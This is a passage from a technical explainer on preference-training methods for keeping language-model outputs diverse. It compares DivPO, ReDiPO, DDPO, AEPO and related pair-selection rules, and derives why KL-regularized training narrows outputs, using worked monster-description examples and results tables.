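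Unlike *EliteReplay*, *ELMER* (Siper, Khalifa and Togelius, 2026) uses preference pairs, but its purpose is to produce a language model that can change a financial trading program by a small, medium or large amount on request. To measure a change, the researchers ran the original program (the parent) and its variant (the child) on the same market data and calculated the fraction of time steps at which their trading signals differed. If the signals differed at 20 of 100 time steps, the distance was 0.2, which is in the medium range of about 0.17 to 0.47.

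Each preference pair contains two children of one parent. The chosen child is the one whose distance best fits the request, and the rejected child falls outside the requested range. Profitability does not decide between them. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 14,735 such pairs with a variant of DPO. In the notation used earlier, its loss is

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\log q(y_w) - \log q(y_l)\big] - \lambda m\Big)$$

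where *m* lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the gap between the two children's distances, and λ is a fixed weight. A wide gap therefore requires a larger lead for the chosen child before the loss becomes small.

After this training, the rank correlation between the requested and actual size of a change was 0.82, compared with 0.31 after imitation training on labelled examples and 0.02 with prompting alone. Evolutionary searches that used the model also found good programs sooner on validation data, but their average result on later market data, 0.45, was no better than the 0.48 with the imitation-trained model.

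Siper and colleagues show that behavioural distance can determine preference labels, but they made their pairs by damaging good programs step by step and reversing the sequence, not by drawing on a quality-diversity archive. They ran MAP-Elites only afterwards, as one of three search methods that used the trained model. *DéjàQ* (2026) does train a language model on the contents of a MAP-Elites archive, but that archive holds problems for the model to solve, not competing responses to a prompt.

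Nobody seems to have published an experiment that fills a quality-diversity archive with responses to ordinary assistant prompts, makes preference pairs from them and trains a general assistant on those pairs. One likely obstacle is that SQL queries can share one list of approaches and one automatic check, while a monster description and a reply to a grieving user need different descriptors and a judge that may be wrong. A fair test would give independent sampling, list prompts and archive search the same budget for each prompt, label all the candidates the same way and compare the trained policies.

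### The cost of 1,000 archives

A developer can estimate that budget from the poetry experiment. Suppose the developer wants a 5 by 5 archive for each of 1,000 prompts and runs 200 iterations per prompt. Each iteration takes one call to write a response and three to judge its quality and its position on the two axes, or 800 calls per prompt. Sampling 16 responses independently for each prompt takes 16 writing calls, plus 16 judging calls if the same judge rates their quality.

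| Method | Writing calls per prompt | Judging calls per prompt | Calls for 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 responses in lists of four | 4 | 16 | 20,000 |
| 16 independent samples | 16 | 16 | 32,000 |
| One request for each of the 25 cells | 25 | 75 | 100,000 |
| Archive search, 200 iterations | 200 | 600 | 800,000 |

The archive search needs 25 times as many calls as independent sampling, or 12.5 times as many counting only the writing calls. A judge that reports quality and both positions in one reply would halve the search's total to 400,000 calls. Judging calls also take less compute than writing calls when the answer is only a word or a number, and a call for a list of four takes more than a call for one response. Even with this many calls, the archives might not be full, since 200 iterations left gaps in the poetry grid.

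A developer could also spend the larger budget on independent samples. If a model writes a certain kind of response 1% of the time, 16 samples have a 15% chance of including it and 200 samples have an 87% chance. For a kind that appears once in 1,000 responses, 200 samples have only an 18% chance. Compute-intensive search therefore makes most sense for kinds of response that are this rare and that the model doesn't produce when a prompt asks for them by name. For other prompts, a list or targeted requests will probably give the annotator enough variety with much less compute.

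## Choosing training pairs from the candidates

Six responses to a prompt can form 15 preference pairs, and 32 can form 496. Most methods keep only a few of these pairs, so a developer can generate an unusual response and still leave it out of training.

### Why best against worst discards variety

The usual rule takes the response with the highest reward as chosen and the one with the lowest reward as rejected. Suppose a developer has these six candidates for the underground monster:

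| Response | Reward | Marginal diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Child spirit | 9.0 | 0.05 |
| Child spirit with another name | 8.8 | 0.05 |
| Blind spider | 8.4 | 0.35 |
| Fungus with miners' voices | 7.9 | 0.40 |
| Sea serpent, which has no place underground | 4.0 | 0.60 |
| Clumsily written child spirit | 3.0 | 0.10 |

Best-against-worst selection pairs the top response about a child spirit with the clumsy one. Training on this pair teaches the model to write well about child spirits. The pair leaves out the spider and fungus responses, although both score nearly as high as the winner.

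Sampling more candidates doesn't solve this. Suppose 90% of the candidates are child spirits, 10% are fungi, and the two kinds are equally good. Then a fungus is the best response for 10% of prompts and the worst for 10%. A fungus beats a spirit in 9% of the pairs and loses to one in another 9%, so the effects cancel and fungi stay rare. If the reward model slightly favours spirits, training on the pairs makes fungi rarer. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, saying that other responses may deserve the same reward as the winner but the training loss doesn't account for them.

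### DivPO: a rare winner against a common loser

Their method, DivPO, still makes one pair per prompt, but it treats reward as a threshold and uses diversity to choose among the responses that pass:

1. Sample responses from the model in training and score them with a reward model.
2. Set a threshold ρ, a percentage of the distance between the lowest and highest reward. Responses within that distance of the top form the high group, and responses within that distance of the bottom form the low group.
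3. Take the most diverse response in the high group as chosen and the least diverse response in the low group as rejected.
4. Train on the pairs with the ordinary DPO loss.

The six rewards span 6.0 points, so a threshold of 20% is 1.2 points. The high group contains every response with a reward of at least 7.8, including the fungus, and the low group contains the sea serpent and the clumsy child spirit. Using the marginal diversities in the table, DivPO selects the fungus as the chosen response and the clumsy child spirit as the rejected one. At 10%, the fungus would fall outside the high group and the spider would be chosen instead. At 0%, the method pairs the highest-reward response with the lowest.

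The fungus response and the clumsily written spirit response differ in both kind and writing quality. A model could lower the loss by learning either difference, much as it could confuse a religious reply with a long one. The pair also leaves out the polished child spirit response, the model's habitual answer.

DivPO works with any diversity measure. Lanchantin and colleagues tried three: how improbable a response is under the model, how rare its words are among the candidates, and a judge model's diversity rating.

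They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to invent people with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. Before training, more than 10% of these people were called Astrid. The researchers divided the number of different values by the number of correctly formatted outputs and averaged over the three attributes:

| Training method | Candidates sampled once | Candidates sampled throughout training |
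|---|---|---|
| DPO | 20% | 9% |
| DivPO, word rarity | 45% | 54% |
| DivPO, improbability | 46% | 46% |

The untrained model scored 24%, which is somewhat inflated because fewer than half of its 10,000 outputs had the right format and a smaller sample contains fewer repeats. The 45.6% increase in diversity reported in the paper's abstract is the difference in percentage points between 54.1% and 8.5%, which is a more than sixfold increase.

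In this task every correctly formatted output had the same reward, so the researchers drew both the chosen and the rejected response from those outputs. These main pairs differed in rarity but not in reward. The researchers also added pairs that preferred a correctly formatted output to an incorrectly formatted one, to keep the model using the right format. DivPO's most impressive result thus comes from a special case in which there is no trade-off between quality and diversity.

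They did compete in the second task, which was to list five words for a story with a given title. The researchers sampled 100 lists for each of 5,000 titles and tested the trained models on 1,000 new titles. They counted the different words in 16 lists per title, where the maximum would be 80, and used a reward model to compare each trained model with the untrained one. These are the results with improbability as the diversity measure:

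| Training method | Different words | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8 | – |
| DPO | 31.1 | 83.5% |
| DivPO, threshold 1% | 26.2 | 87.9% |
| DivPO, threshold 10% | 34.3 | 84.1% |
| DivPO, threshold 30% | 54.3 | 67.7% |
| DivPO, threshold 50% | 72.1 | 39.7% |

At a threshold of 30%, DivPO produced 75% more different words than DPO, the story result given in the abstract. The abstract also reports similar win rates, but the win rate at this setting was 16 points lower. At a threshold of 10%, the win rates matched, but DivPO produced only 10% more different words. The threshold works well for adjusting the balance between quality and variety, but it doesn't remove the trade-off.

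In a third test, the untrained Llama model expanded the word lists into one-paragraph stories. Stories based on lists from DivPO at 30% contained 15% more distinct words than those based on lists from DPO. Much of the variety in the keywords evidently disappeared once the same model wrote the stories, and counting words doesn't measure whether the plots differed.

### ReDiPO: a rare winner against an equally good loser

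Samuel and colleagues argue that choosing better pairs isn't enough if the model no longer writes the rarer kinds. Their method, ReDiPO, therefore brings in the base model:

1. For each prompt, sample 16 responses from the base model and 16 from the instruction-trained model.
2. Have the instruction-trained model rewrite each base response in its own style, keeping the topic, stance and facts.
3. Use a judge model to remove unsafe responses. Then remove any response whose reward is below 85% of the average for the instruction-trained model's responses to that prompt. Drop the prompt if fewer than ten responses remain, or fewer than two from the base model.
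4. Compute the marginal diversity of each remaining response.
5. List every pair whose rewards differ by no more than a tolerance ε, and label the response with the higher marginal diversity as chosen.
6. Rank these pairs by their gap in marginal diversity and keep the top quarter, with a limit on how many pairs one response can enter. Train the instruction-trained model on them with DPO.

Suppose the instruction-trained model wrote the three child spirits and the other three monsters are rewritten base responses. The spirits' average reward is 6.9, so the cut-off is 5.9, and the sea serpent and the clumsy spirit drop out. The real filter would discard a prompt with only four responses left, but we ignore that here and assume the remaining responses keep their marginal diversities. The widest gap in marginal diversity is then 0.35, between the fungus and either child spirit. If the tolerance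 allows a reward difference of 1.1, ReDiPO labels the fungus as preferred over the top child spirit, even though the child spirit has a higher reward.

| Rule | Chosen | Rejected | What the pair teaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best against worst | Child spirit, 9.0 | Clumsy child spirit, 3.0 | Write better about the same monster |
| DivPO at 20% | Fungus, 7.9 | Clumsy child spirit, 3.0 | Write better, or write about a rarer monster |
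| ReDiPO | Fungus, 7.9 | Child spirit, 9.0 | Write about a rarer monster |

If the rewards follow the Bradley-Terry formula, 75% of annotators would choose the child spirit over the fungus. The developer reverses that preference in the ReDiPO pair on the grounds that both monsters are good enough. That is reasonable for a game designer who wants ideas, but it would be hard to defend if the reward difference reflected a factual error.

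ReDiPO can also reverse the labels, because a near-duplicate lowers a response's marginal diversity. If the base model wrote a second fungus at a distance of 0.04 from the first, the first fungus would score 0.04, below the child spirit's 0.05, and the same rule would label the child spirit as chosen. With up to 32 responses per prompt, a good but uncommon kind may well appear twice. Keeping one response from each group of near-duplicates before computing the scores would avoid this, though it would discard information about how common each kind is.

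### The comparison on three models

Samuel and colleagues started with 5,535 prompts for brainstorming, creative writing and open questions, and trained three open models. The reward filter removed between 48% and 59% of the responses that had passed the safety check. After all filters, 1,925 to 3,452 prompts remained per model, with about 16,000 to 31,000 pairs. The table shows the average number of distinct answers out of ten on 100 prompts from NoveltyBench:

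| Model version | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 8.78 | 8.17 | 8.79 |
| Instruction-trained | 2.56 | 5.57 | 5.16 |
| Same, told to give unusual answers | 3.75 | 6.34 | 5.21 |
| DPO on the widest reward gaps | 2.56 | 5.17 | 3.67 |
| DivPO | 2.57 | 5.23 | 4.97 |
| ReDiPO | 6.00 | 7.43 | 7.42 |

ReDiPO raised the count by 134%, 33% and 44% compared with the instruction-trained models, while DivPO changed it by 0%, −6% and −4%. When Samuel and colleagues asked the Llama model ten times to name a combat sport, the DPO version answered "boxing" every time and the DivPO version eight times. The ReDiPO version named five different sports, most often boxing (four times).

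The monster prompt shows why the counts should be read with some caution. Samuel and colleagues describe all ten of the DPO model's monsters as the same type of translucent child spirit, yet they list eight distinct answers, apparently because the monsters had different names. ReDiPO's ten answers were more varied, including a watcher made of broken glass, a spider and a stone that had been a lost pet, but the count alone would have made DPO look varied too.

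The other benchmarks changed less. ReDiPO's score for following checkable instructions stayed about the same on Qwen, rose from 82% to 84% on OLMo and fell from 74% to 68% on Llama. All three models complied with slightly fewer harmful requests than before, but the confidence intervals overlap, so we can't conclude that ReDiPO made them safer. It does seem to have done no large damage to safety in these tests. By contrast, DPO on the pairs with the widest reward gaps raised Llama's compliance with harmful requests from 23% to 37%.

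To find out which steps mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time on OLMo:

| Version | Distinct answers out of ten |
|---|---|
| No further training | 5.57 |
| Random pairs from the filtered candidates | 5.76 |
| Without rewriting the base responses | 6.64 |
| Without the reward tolerance | 7.18 |
| Without the reward filter | 7.21 |
| Full ReDiPO | 7.43 |

Choosing pairs at random from the same candidates removed nearly all of the gain, which is the best evidence that pair selection itself matters. Rewriting also helped considerably, perhaps because it hides which model wrote a response.

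The evidence for the two quality controls is weaker. Removing either lowered some quality and safety scores, but by less than the margins of error. The researchers recommend keeping the top quarter of pairs, but in their tests keeping half gave more distinct answers at two of the three tolerances.

Every result comes from a single training run, so the confidence intervals reflect uncertainty from the test prompts but not variation between training runs. The models had at most 8 billion parameters and were trained with LoRA, which updates small added sets of weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

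The rewriting step didn't always preserve the topic either. One of the researchers checked 30 rewrites per model:

| Topic preserved | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully | 15 | 21 | 24 |
| Partly | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Not at all | 9 | 2 | 4 |

The failures on Qwen came mostly from empty or incoherent base responses. These gave the rewriter nothing to preserve, so it probably wrote the final response from scratch. Qwen still showed the largest gain, which suggests that the method can work even with many bad rewrites, or that some of the variety came from the rewriting itself.

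### Why DivPO did well in one paper and not in the other

The two papers tested DivPO on quite different problems. Lanchantin and colleagues trained and tested on the same request for a random person, and their word-list experiment used the same template for every title. Samuel and colleagues trained on thousands of mixed prompts and tested on a separate benchmark. Training a model to vary first names doesn't necessarily make it vary its answers to unrelated prompts, such as a request to describe a monster.

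The two papers also counted different things, although both used improbability to pick diverse responses. In a list of five words, an improbable response contains unusual words, which Lanchantin and colleagues counted. A longer answer may be improbable because of odd phrasing, even though its monster is still a child spirit, and NoveltyBench gives little or no credit for phrasing. On that benchmark, the DivPO version of Llama wrote 182 words per answer, compared with 131 before training, so it had learned to write differently without offering more kinds of answer.

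Quality differences within pairs may also matter. In the task about people, the two responses in each main DivPO pair had equal rewards. But on ordinary prompts, the chosen response also scores higher than the rejected one, so the model can reduce the loss by improving its writing. ReDiPO largely prevents this.

Finally, DivPO in its original form samples candidates only from the model in training, so if all 16 are child spirits, the one it selects as most diverse will also be a child spirit.

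Neither paper separates these explanations. Running DivPO on ReDiPO's candidates, with marginal diversity as the measure, would help do so. Until someone does that, the comparison mainly shows that one version of DivPO doesn't carry over to general assistant prompts, and it doesn't contradict the original results on short, structured outputs.

### DDPO: changing the weights and keeping the labels

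Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, put diversity into the training objective. They compute a deviation δ for each response, which measures how much it differs from the other responses to the same prompt. Their version of DPO, called DDPO, multiplies the loss for each pair by the deviation of the chosen response:

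$$\ell_{\mathrm{DDPO}} = \delta(y_w)\,\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}}$$

The six monsters show what this does. Suppose a developer trains on all 15 pairs, labels them by reward and uses marginal diversity as the deviation. At the start of training, ordinary DPO pushes equally hard on every pair. If we count +1 for each pair a response wins and −1 for each it loses, we get its overall push. DDPO replaces each 1 with the winner's deviation:

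| Response | Push with DPO | Push with DDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Child spirit | +5 | +0.25 |
| Child spirit with another name | +3 | +0.15 |
| Blind spider | +1 | +0.95 |
| Fungus | −1 | +0.35 |
| Sea serpent | −3 | −0.25 |
| Clumsy child spirit | −5 | −1.45 |

Ordinary DPO pushes the fungus down, even though it is good, because it loses to three better monsters. DDPO pushes it up, because two of the winners are near-duplicates and the losses therefore count for less. The labels don't change, so the child spirit still beats the fungus, but that pair has a weight of 0.05. One drawback of the weighting is that it pushes the sea serpent down only slightly, because the serpent is unusual and beats the clumsy spirit once.

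In practice DDPO has mostly used human writing. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* notes that the method needs human-written responses to the training prompts, and that the recipe first fine-tunes the model on them. Samuel and colleagues compared it with ReDiPO on Qwen, using 5,500 writing prompts from DDPO's own training data:

| Measure | Before training | ReDiPO | DDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
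| Distinct answers out of ten | 2.6 | 5.9 | 6.8 |
| Conversation quality (1 to 10) | 7.5 | 7.4 | 5.3 |
| Checkable instructions followed | 82% | 82% | 57% |
| Harmful requests that succeeded | 4% | 8% | 30% |

DDPO produced more variety, but the model became much worse at following instructions and refusing harmful requests. The comparison doesn't show whether the weighted loss caused this, because DDPO trained on human-written stories while ReDiPO trained on assistant-style responses. Training on fiction could weaken a model's refusals whatever the loss. Training with ordinary DPO on the same stories would have been the right control.

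Creative writing gives another reason not to rely on a single diversity score. The workshop paper *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that the openings and emotional arcs of stories became less varied even in a model trained with methods meant to preserve diversity.

### AEPO: choosing which two responses people should compare

DivPO and ReDiPO need a reward for every candidate, which is cheap with a reward model and expensive with human annotators. Jinnai and Honda (2024), in *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, consider a developer who can generate many responses but can pay for labels on only two per prompt. Their method, AEPO, selects the two before anyone has judged them:

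1. Sample up to 128 responses to the prompt.
2. Compute how similar each pair of responses is, using embeddings.
3. Select the two responses that are most typical of the whole set and least similar to each other.
4. Ask the annotator which of the two is better, and train on the result with DPO.

For two responses *a* and *b*, the third step maximises

$$t(a) + t(b) - \lambda\, u(a,b)$$

where *u* is the similarity between two responses, *t* is a response's average similarity to the others, and λ sets the weight on diversity. Jinnai and Honda use typicality as a stand-in for quality, since a garbled or irrelevant text usually resembles few others. For open-ended prompts, this stand-in also favours whatever the model writes most often.

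We can apply this to the monsters by choosing similarities that match the marginal diversities. Suppose the polished spirits have a similarity of 0.95 to each other and 0.90 to the clumsy one. The spider has a similarity of 0.65 to each spirit, the fungus 0.60 to each spirit and to the spider, and the sea serpent 0.40 to everything. With λ at 0, AEPO selects the two polished child spirits, and the annotator learns only which name is nicer to read. With λ at 0.5, it pairs a polished spirit with either the spider or the fungus, which are tied. With λ at 1, it pairs a spirit with the sea serpent. A moderate weight gives the most useful comparison here, but the best value depends on the prompt.

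The researchers tested AEPO on Mistral-7B with three sets of prompts. The main alternative was to label several responses per prompt and keep the best and the worst, with fewer prompts so that the total number of labels stayed the same. The table shows how often the trained model beat the original, as judged by a reward model:

| Labels | AlpacaFarm (general requests) | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
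|---|---|---|---|
| 2 random responses, all prompts | 57.1% | 68.3% | 61.5% |
| 4 responses, half the prompts | 58.2% | 69.4% | 62.1% |
| 8 responses, a quarter of the prompts | 58.0% | 64.2% | 63.0% |
| AEPO, 2 selected responses, all prompts | 60.3% | 71.6% | 62.1% |
| 128 responses, all prompts (64 times the labels) | 67.3% | 72.4% | 64.9% |

AEPO did best within the budget on general requests and harmlessness. On harmlessness, it came within a point of the method that used 64 times as many labels. For helpfulness, labelling eight responses on a quarter of the prompts worked better than AEPO. AEPO also scored slightly below random pairs on helpfulness under a second reward model, at 59.5% compared with 60.7%.

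The results support balancing the two terms of the formula. With λ at 0, AEPO's win rate on general requests was only 55.3%, lower than that of random selection. Two typical responses are often nearly identical, so a label comparing them carries little information.

These gains are modest, and a reward model rather than a person labelled the responses. Other reward models evaluated the result. The experiment also didn't measure whether the trained models gave more varied answers. AEPO uses diversity to make labels more informative, but its objective doesn't encourage the policy to keep that diversity.

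### How bad should the rejected response be?

Pairing the best response with the worst also causes problems when developers sample many responses. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, increased the number of samples per prompt from 5 to 200. The models trained on best-worst pairs mostly stopped improving or got worse, even though the best response should get better with more samples.

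To find out why, the researchers summarized each prompt's rewards by their mean μ and standard deviation σ. For each prompt, they picked seven responses: those with the lowest and highest rewards, and those closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ. They trained four models on each of the 21 possible pairs, 84 in all. The best results came from a chosen response near the top and a rejected one around μ − 2σ. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing the responses at μ + 2σ and μ − 2σ gave a 48.2% win rate on AlpacaEval 2, about three points more than pairing the highest with the lowest.

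The rejected response can also be too good. Pairing a chosen response at μ + 2σ with a rejected one at μ + σ gave only 34.6%. Best-worst pairs had the lowest training loss of the six sets the researchers tracked, which they take as a sign of overfitting. The worst of 200 responses is probably easy to recognise as bad, so the model learns little from rejecting it.

Xiao and colleagues turned this into a simple recipe that rejects the worst of five random responses and chooses the best of all the samples. They describe the worst of five as a good substitute for μ − 2σ. If rewards are normally distributed, however, the worst of five averages only about 1.2σ below the mean, while the worst of 200 averages about 2.7σ below. The recipe may therefore work because the rejected response isn't extreme, and its exact position may matter less.

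With 400 samples, the recipe gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a win rate of 49.1%, compared with 42.0% from pairing the best response with the worst. But an earlier published result had reached 48.2% with best-worst pairs from only five samples, so the recipe's benefit is mostly that it keeps extra samples from lowering the win rate.

Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, look at everything else that differs between the two responses. They call a difference noise if it has nothing to do with what the model should learn, such as tone in a factual answer. Their measure, the distance-calibrated reward margin, is

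$$\mathrm{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_w - r_l) - 0.5}{e + p + 1}$$

where σ is again the logistic function, *r*_w and *r*_l are the two rewards, *e* is the number of tokens one would have to change to turn one response into the other, and *p* is the gap between their log-probabilities under the reference policy. A high score means a clear difference in quality with few other differences.

Across many training sets, the average DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the improvement on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.43 for the reward margin alone. The researchers then reselected training pairs by taking the pair with the highest DCRM from each prompt's existing candidates. For Llama-3.2-1B, this raised the win rate from 22.8% to 24.8% with the model's own responses. For Llama-2-7B, the win rate was 22.4% before and after. Selecting for small distances without the reward margin lowered the win rate to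 14.8%, because a model learns very little from near-identical responses.

Noise in the training pairs can make a model worse. In one dataset, a stronger model always supplied the chosen response and a weaker one the rejected response. The trained models picked up stylistic features of the chosen responses, such as their more frequent emojis. Llama-3.2-1B's score fell from 14.2% before training to 10.3% after.

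DCRM can work against diversity. The logistic function flattens large reward gaps, so among the six monsters, the numerator is almost the same for preferring the polished child spirit to the clumsy child spirit (0.498) as for preferring the fungus to the clumsy spirit (0.493). The two spirits presumably share more of their wording, so DCRM would select them. That choice is sensible for teaching the model to write well, but it again leaves out the fungus.

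ReDiPO's labels record diversity, so it can pair responses with different content and similar rewards without contradicting either finding. The gap in marginal diversity serves the same purpose as the reward margin in the other methods, and any difference in quality is noise. In both cases, the two responses should differ clearly in what the model is meant to learn from the label and as little as possible in everything else. DivPO's pair of the fungus and the clumsy spirit is harder to learn from because the model has to learn two things from one label.

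### A rule for choosing a method

A developer should start by taking a sample of prompts and counting how many kinds of good response each candidate set contains. If the usual number is one, the developer needs better candidates first, for example from list prompts or rewritten base-model responses. If there are several good kinds, the choice depends on what the labels should teach:

- **Better answers of any kind.** Choose the best response and reject a moderately bad one from the same source, such as the worst of five. Among pairs with a similar reward margin, prefer the one with fewer other differences.
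- **More kinds of equally acceptable answer.** Use ReDiPO's reward-matched pairs. Set the tolerance by showing people some of the pairs and checking that they would accept either response. *DIVE* (2025), which selects varied responses greedily, likewise removes outliers first.
- **Variety in short outputs with a fixed format.** DivPO is simpler and has good results here. Start with a low threshold, and raise it only while quality stays acceptable.
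- **Variety in a model that only writes fiction.** DDPO is an option if human-written stories are available, but the model needs new safety and instruction tests afterwards.
- **What people prefer, with few labels to spend.** Use AEPO to pick the two responses, and compare it with random pairs on a small batch before spending the full budget.

For the grieving user, the developer should use diversity to select which replies human raters see, then let the raters choose between them. If the label always favoured the rarer, religious reply, the model would learn to give religious comfort to people who never asked for it.

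## Why training narrows the model even when the candidates are diverse

A developer can generate varied candidates, choose good pairs from them and still end up with a model that gives nearly the same answer every time. This happens partly because annotators tend to favour familiar text, which biases the labels. The training objective then turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability.

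### The first careful measurements

By 2022, a few studies had reported that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the policy against a reward model, made outputs more alike. They mostly counted repeated words in particular settings. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) examined the training stages separately and used several measures of diversity.

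The experiment compared three ways of getting LLaMA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts. The first trained the model to imitate human summaries. The second trained that imitation model further with RLHF. The third, best-of-16, left the imitation model unchanged, drew 16 summaries of each post and kept the one with the highest reward.

For each of 500 posts, the researchers sampled 16 summaries from the imitation model and 16 from the RLHF model. The RLHF summaries of a post were much more alike, both in wording and as measured by embedding distance. A third measure, based on how often sentences imply or contradict one another, showed no meaningful difference between the models.

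The RLHF model's summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike than the imitation model's. Best-of-16 used the same reward model but showed no such loss of diversity, measured by wording or embedding distance. So the reward model alone can't explain the loss, and the way training uses the rewards must matter too.

Although the RLHF model's summaries were less varied, GPT-4, acting as the judge, preferred them to the imitation model's, even for news articles, which neither model had trained on. The researchers found no meaningful difference in diversity between models trained to follow general instructions. They suspect that their measures work poorly on longer answers, so this result doesn't show that those models kept their variety. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, a 2024 workshop paper, reports that imitation and reward-based training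 affect the variety of next-token predictions and of whole outputs differently.

### The optimum of the training objective

The formula for the best policy, which showed earlier why missing responses matter, also shows where the narrowing comes from. To derive it, note that for a single prompt the average reward minus the KL penalty equals

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right]$$

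The denominators don't add up to one, but dividing each by their sum *Z* gives a probability distribution:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The objective then becomes β log *Z* minus β times the KL divergence from the policy to π\*. Training doesn't change *Z*, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when the policy equals π\*, so π\* is the optimum. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, therefore treat training as matching a target distribution. If the target is narrow, a better training algorithm only brings the policy closer to it.

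### Annotators prefer familiar text

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed verbalized sampling, trace part of the problem to the labels. They argue that annotators favour text that is more probable under a base model, even when a less probable response is just as good, and they call this typicality bias. It fits older findings in psychology that people tend to like what they have met before and to judge text that is easy to read as truer and better.

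The researchers model the bias by adding a term to the reward:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here *r*_true is the response's real usefulness, the reference policy is a base model, and α is the weight that annotators give to familiarity. If α is zero, they judge only usefulness.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate human ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses with equal correctness ratings and tested whether the response with the higher likelihood under the base model also got the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of 0.07. A response's predicted chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when the difference in likelihood went from one standard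 deviation below average to one above.

Equally correct responses can still differ in clarity. A clumsy sentence is both unlikely and less helpful, so the estimate may include some real differences in quality. The researchers also checked four preference datasets with five base models and found that the preferred response was the more likely one in 54% to 62% of pairs, though this comparison did not control for correctness. GPT-4, not people, labelled one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, so human psychology can't be the whole explanation.

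Putting the biased reward into the optimum shows what the bias does:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}\; e^{r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Among equally useful responses, the last factor is the same, so only the power γ matters, and a γ above 1 shifts probability toward the more familiar responses. Suppose the reference policy writes two equally good kinds of monster, child spirits 80% of the time and fungi 20% of the time, and treat each kind as one response. With γ at 2, the ratio of spirits to fungi rises from 4 to 16, or 94% spirits. With γ at 3, it rises to 64, or 98% spirits.

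The formula for γ uses the total log-probability of a response, but Zhang and colleagues estimated their α of 0.57 from the average log-probability per token. For two responses of 200 tokens each, the matching α is 0.57/200, or about 0.003, which gives a γ of only 1.03 at a β of 0.1. Using 0.57 directly would wrongly give 6.7 at the same β.

The bias can still have a large effect, because small differences per token add up over 200 tokens. Suppose one of two equally useful responses has a log-probability that is 0.1 higher per token on average. Its reward is 0.057 higher, and annotators would choose it 51.4% of the time, so the bias would barely show in the labels. Training to the optimum multiplies its probability relative to the other response by about 1.8 at a β of 0.1, and by about 300 at a β of 0.01, where the bias can dominate the trained model.

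Varied candidates don't remove this bias. Even if every candidate set contained a good fungus, annotators would still choose it slightly less often than an equally good spirit. Collecting more comparisons would only measure their preference more precisely.

### How the objective magnifies a difference

The optimum also gives an exact rule for comparing two responses. Dividing the probability of one by that of the other cancels *Z*, and taking logarithms gives the result that GX-Chen and colleagues build on:

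$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

The first term on the right is the preference that the reference policy already had. The second is the reward gap divided by β, and this division does most of the narrowing. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and their rewards differ by 0.1. In the Bradley-Terry model, annotators would choose the better one 52.5% of the time. At the optimum, the difference is much larger:

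| β | How many times likelier the better response becomes |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 |
| 0.05 | 7.4 |
| 0.01 | 22,000 |
| 0.001 | about 10⁴³ |

GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives 0.01 to 0.1 as the typical range for RLHF and DPO, so the last row is an extreme case for preference training. The second response already disappears in the row above it.

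Slocum and colleagues apply the same reasoning to annotators who disagree. If 80% of them prefer one response and 20% the other, the Bradley-Terry model gives a reward gap of log 4, or 1.39. At a β of 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of the first response over the second by 4¹⁰, about a million. If the reference policy wrote both equally often, the trained model gives the majority's response 99.9999% of the time. Even a split of 51% to 49% becomes 98% to 2% at a β of 0.01.

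Equal rewards don't restore variety either. The second term is then zero, so the ratio of the two responses is the same as under the reference policy, whatever the value of β. If the reference policy wrote nine spirits for every fungus, the optimal policy does too. Equal rewards are common when a program checks answers, because every correct answer gets the same reward.

When a rarer response has a higher reward, β determines which one the optimum favours. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example with two good modes:

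| | Common mode | Rare mode |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| Log-probability under the reference policy | −4.05 | −5.95 |

The modes are equally likely when β equals the reward gap divided by the gap in log-probability, which is 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. At a β of 0.15, the common mode is still somewhat more likely. At 0.10, the rare one is 1.8 times as likely, and at 0.01 it is about ten billion times as likely. The balance point is different for every pair of responses, but a developer normally sets one β for the whole dataset, so tuning β can't balance all the good responses to all the prompts.

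Some researchers have tried reversing the KL penalty, so that it measures the divergence from the reference policy to the trained policy. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the reversed penalty has a different optimum that can also be narrow, although it is usually expected to force the policy to cover everything the reference does. Like the original penalty, it leaves the ratio between the probabilities of responses with equal rewards unchanged.

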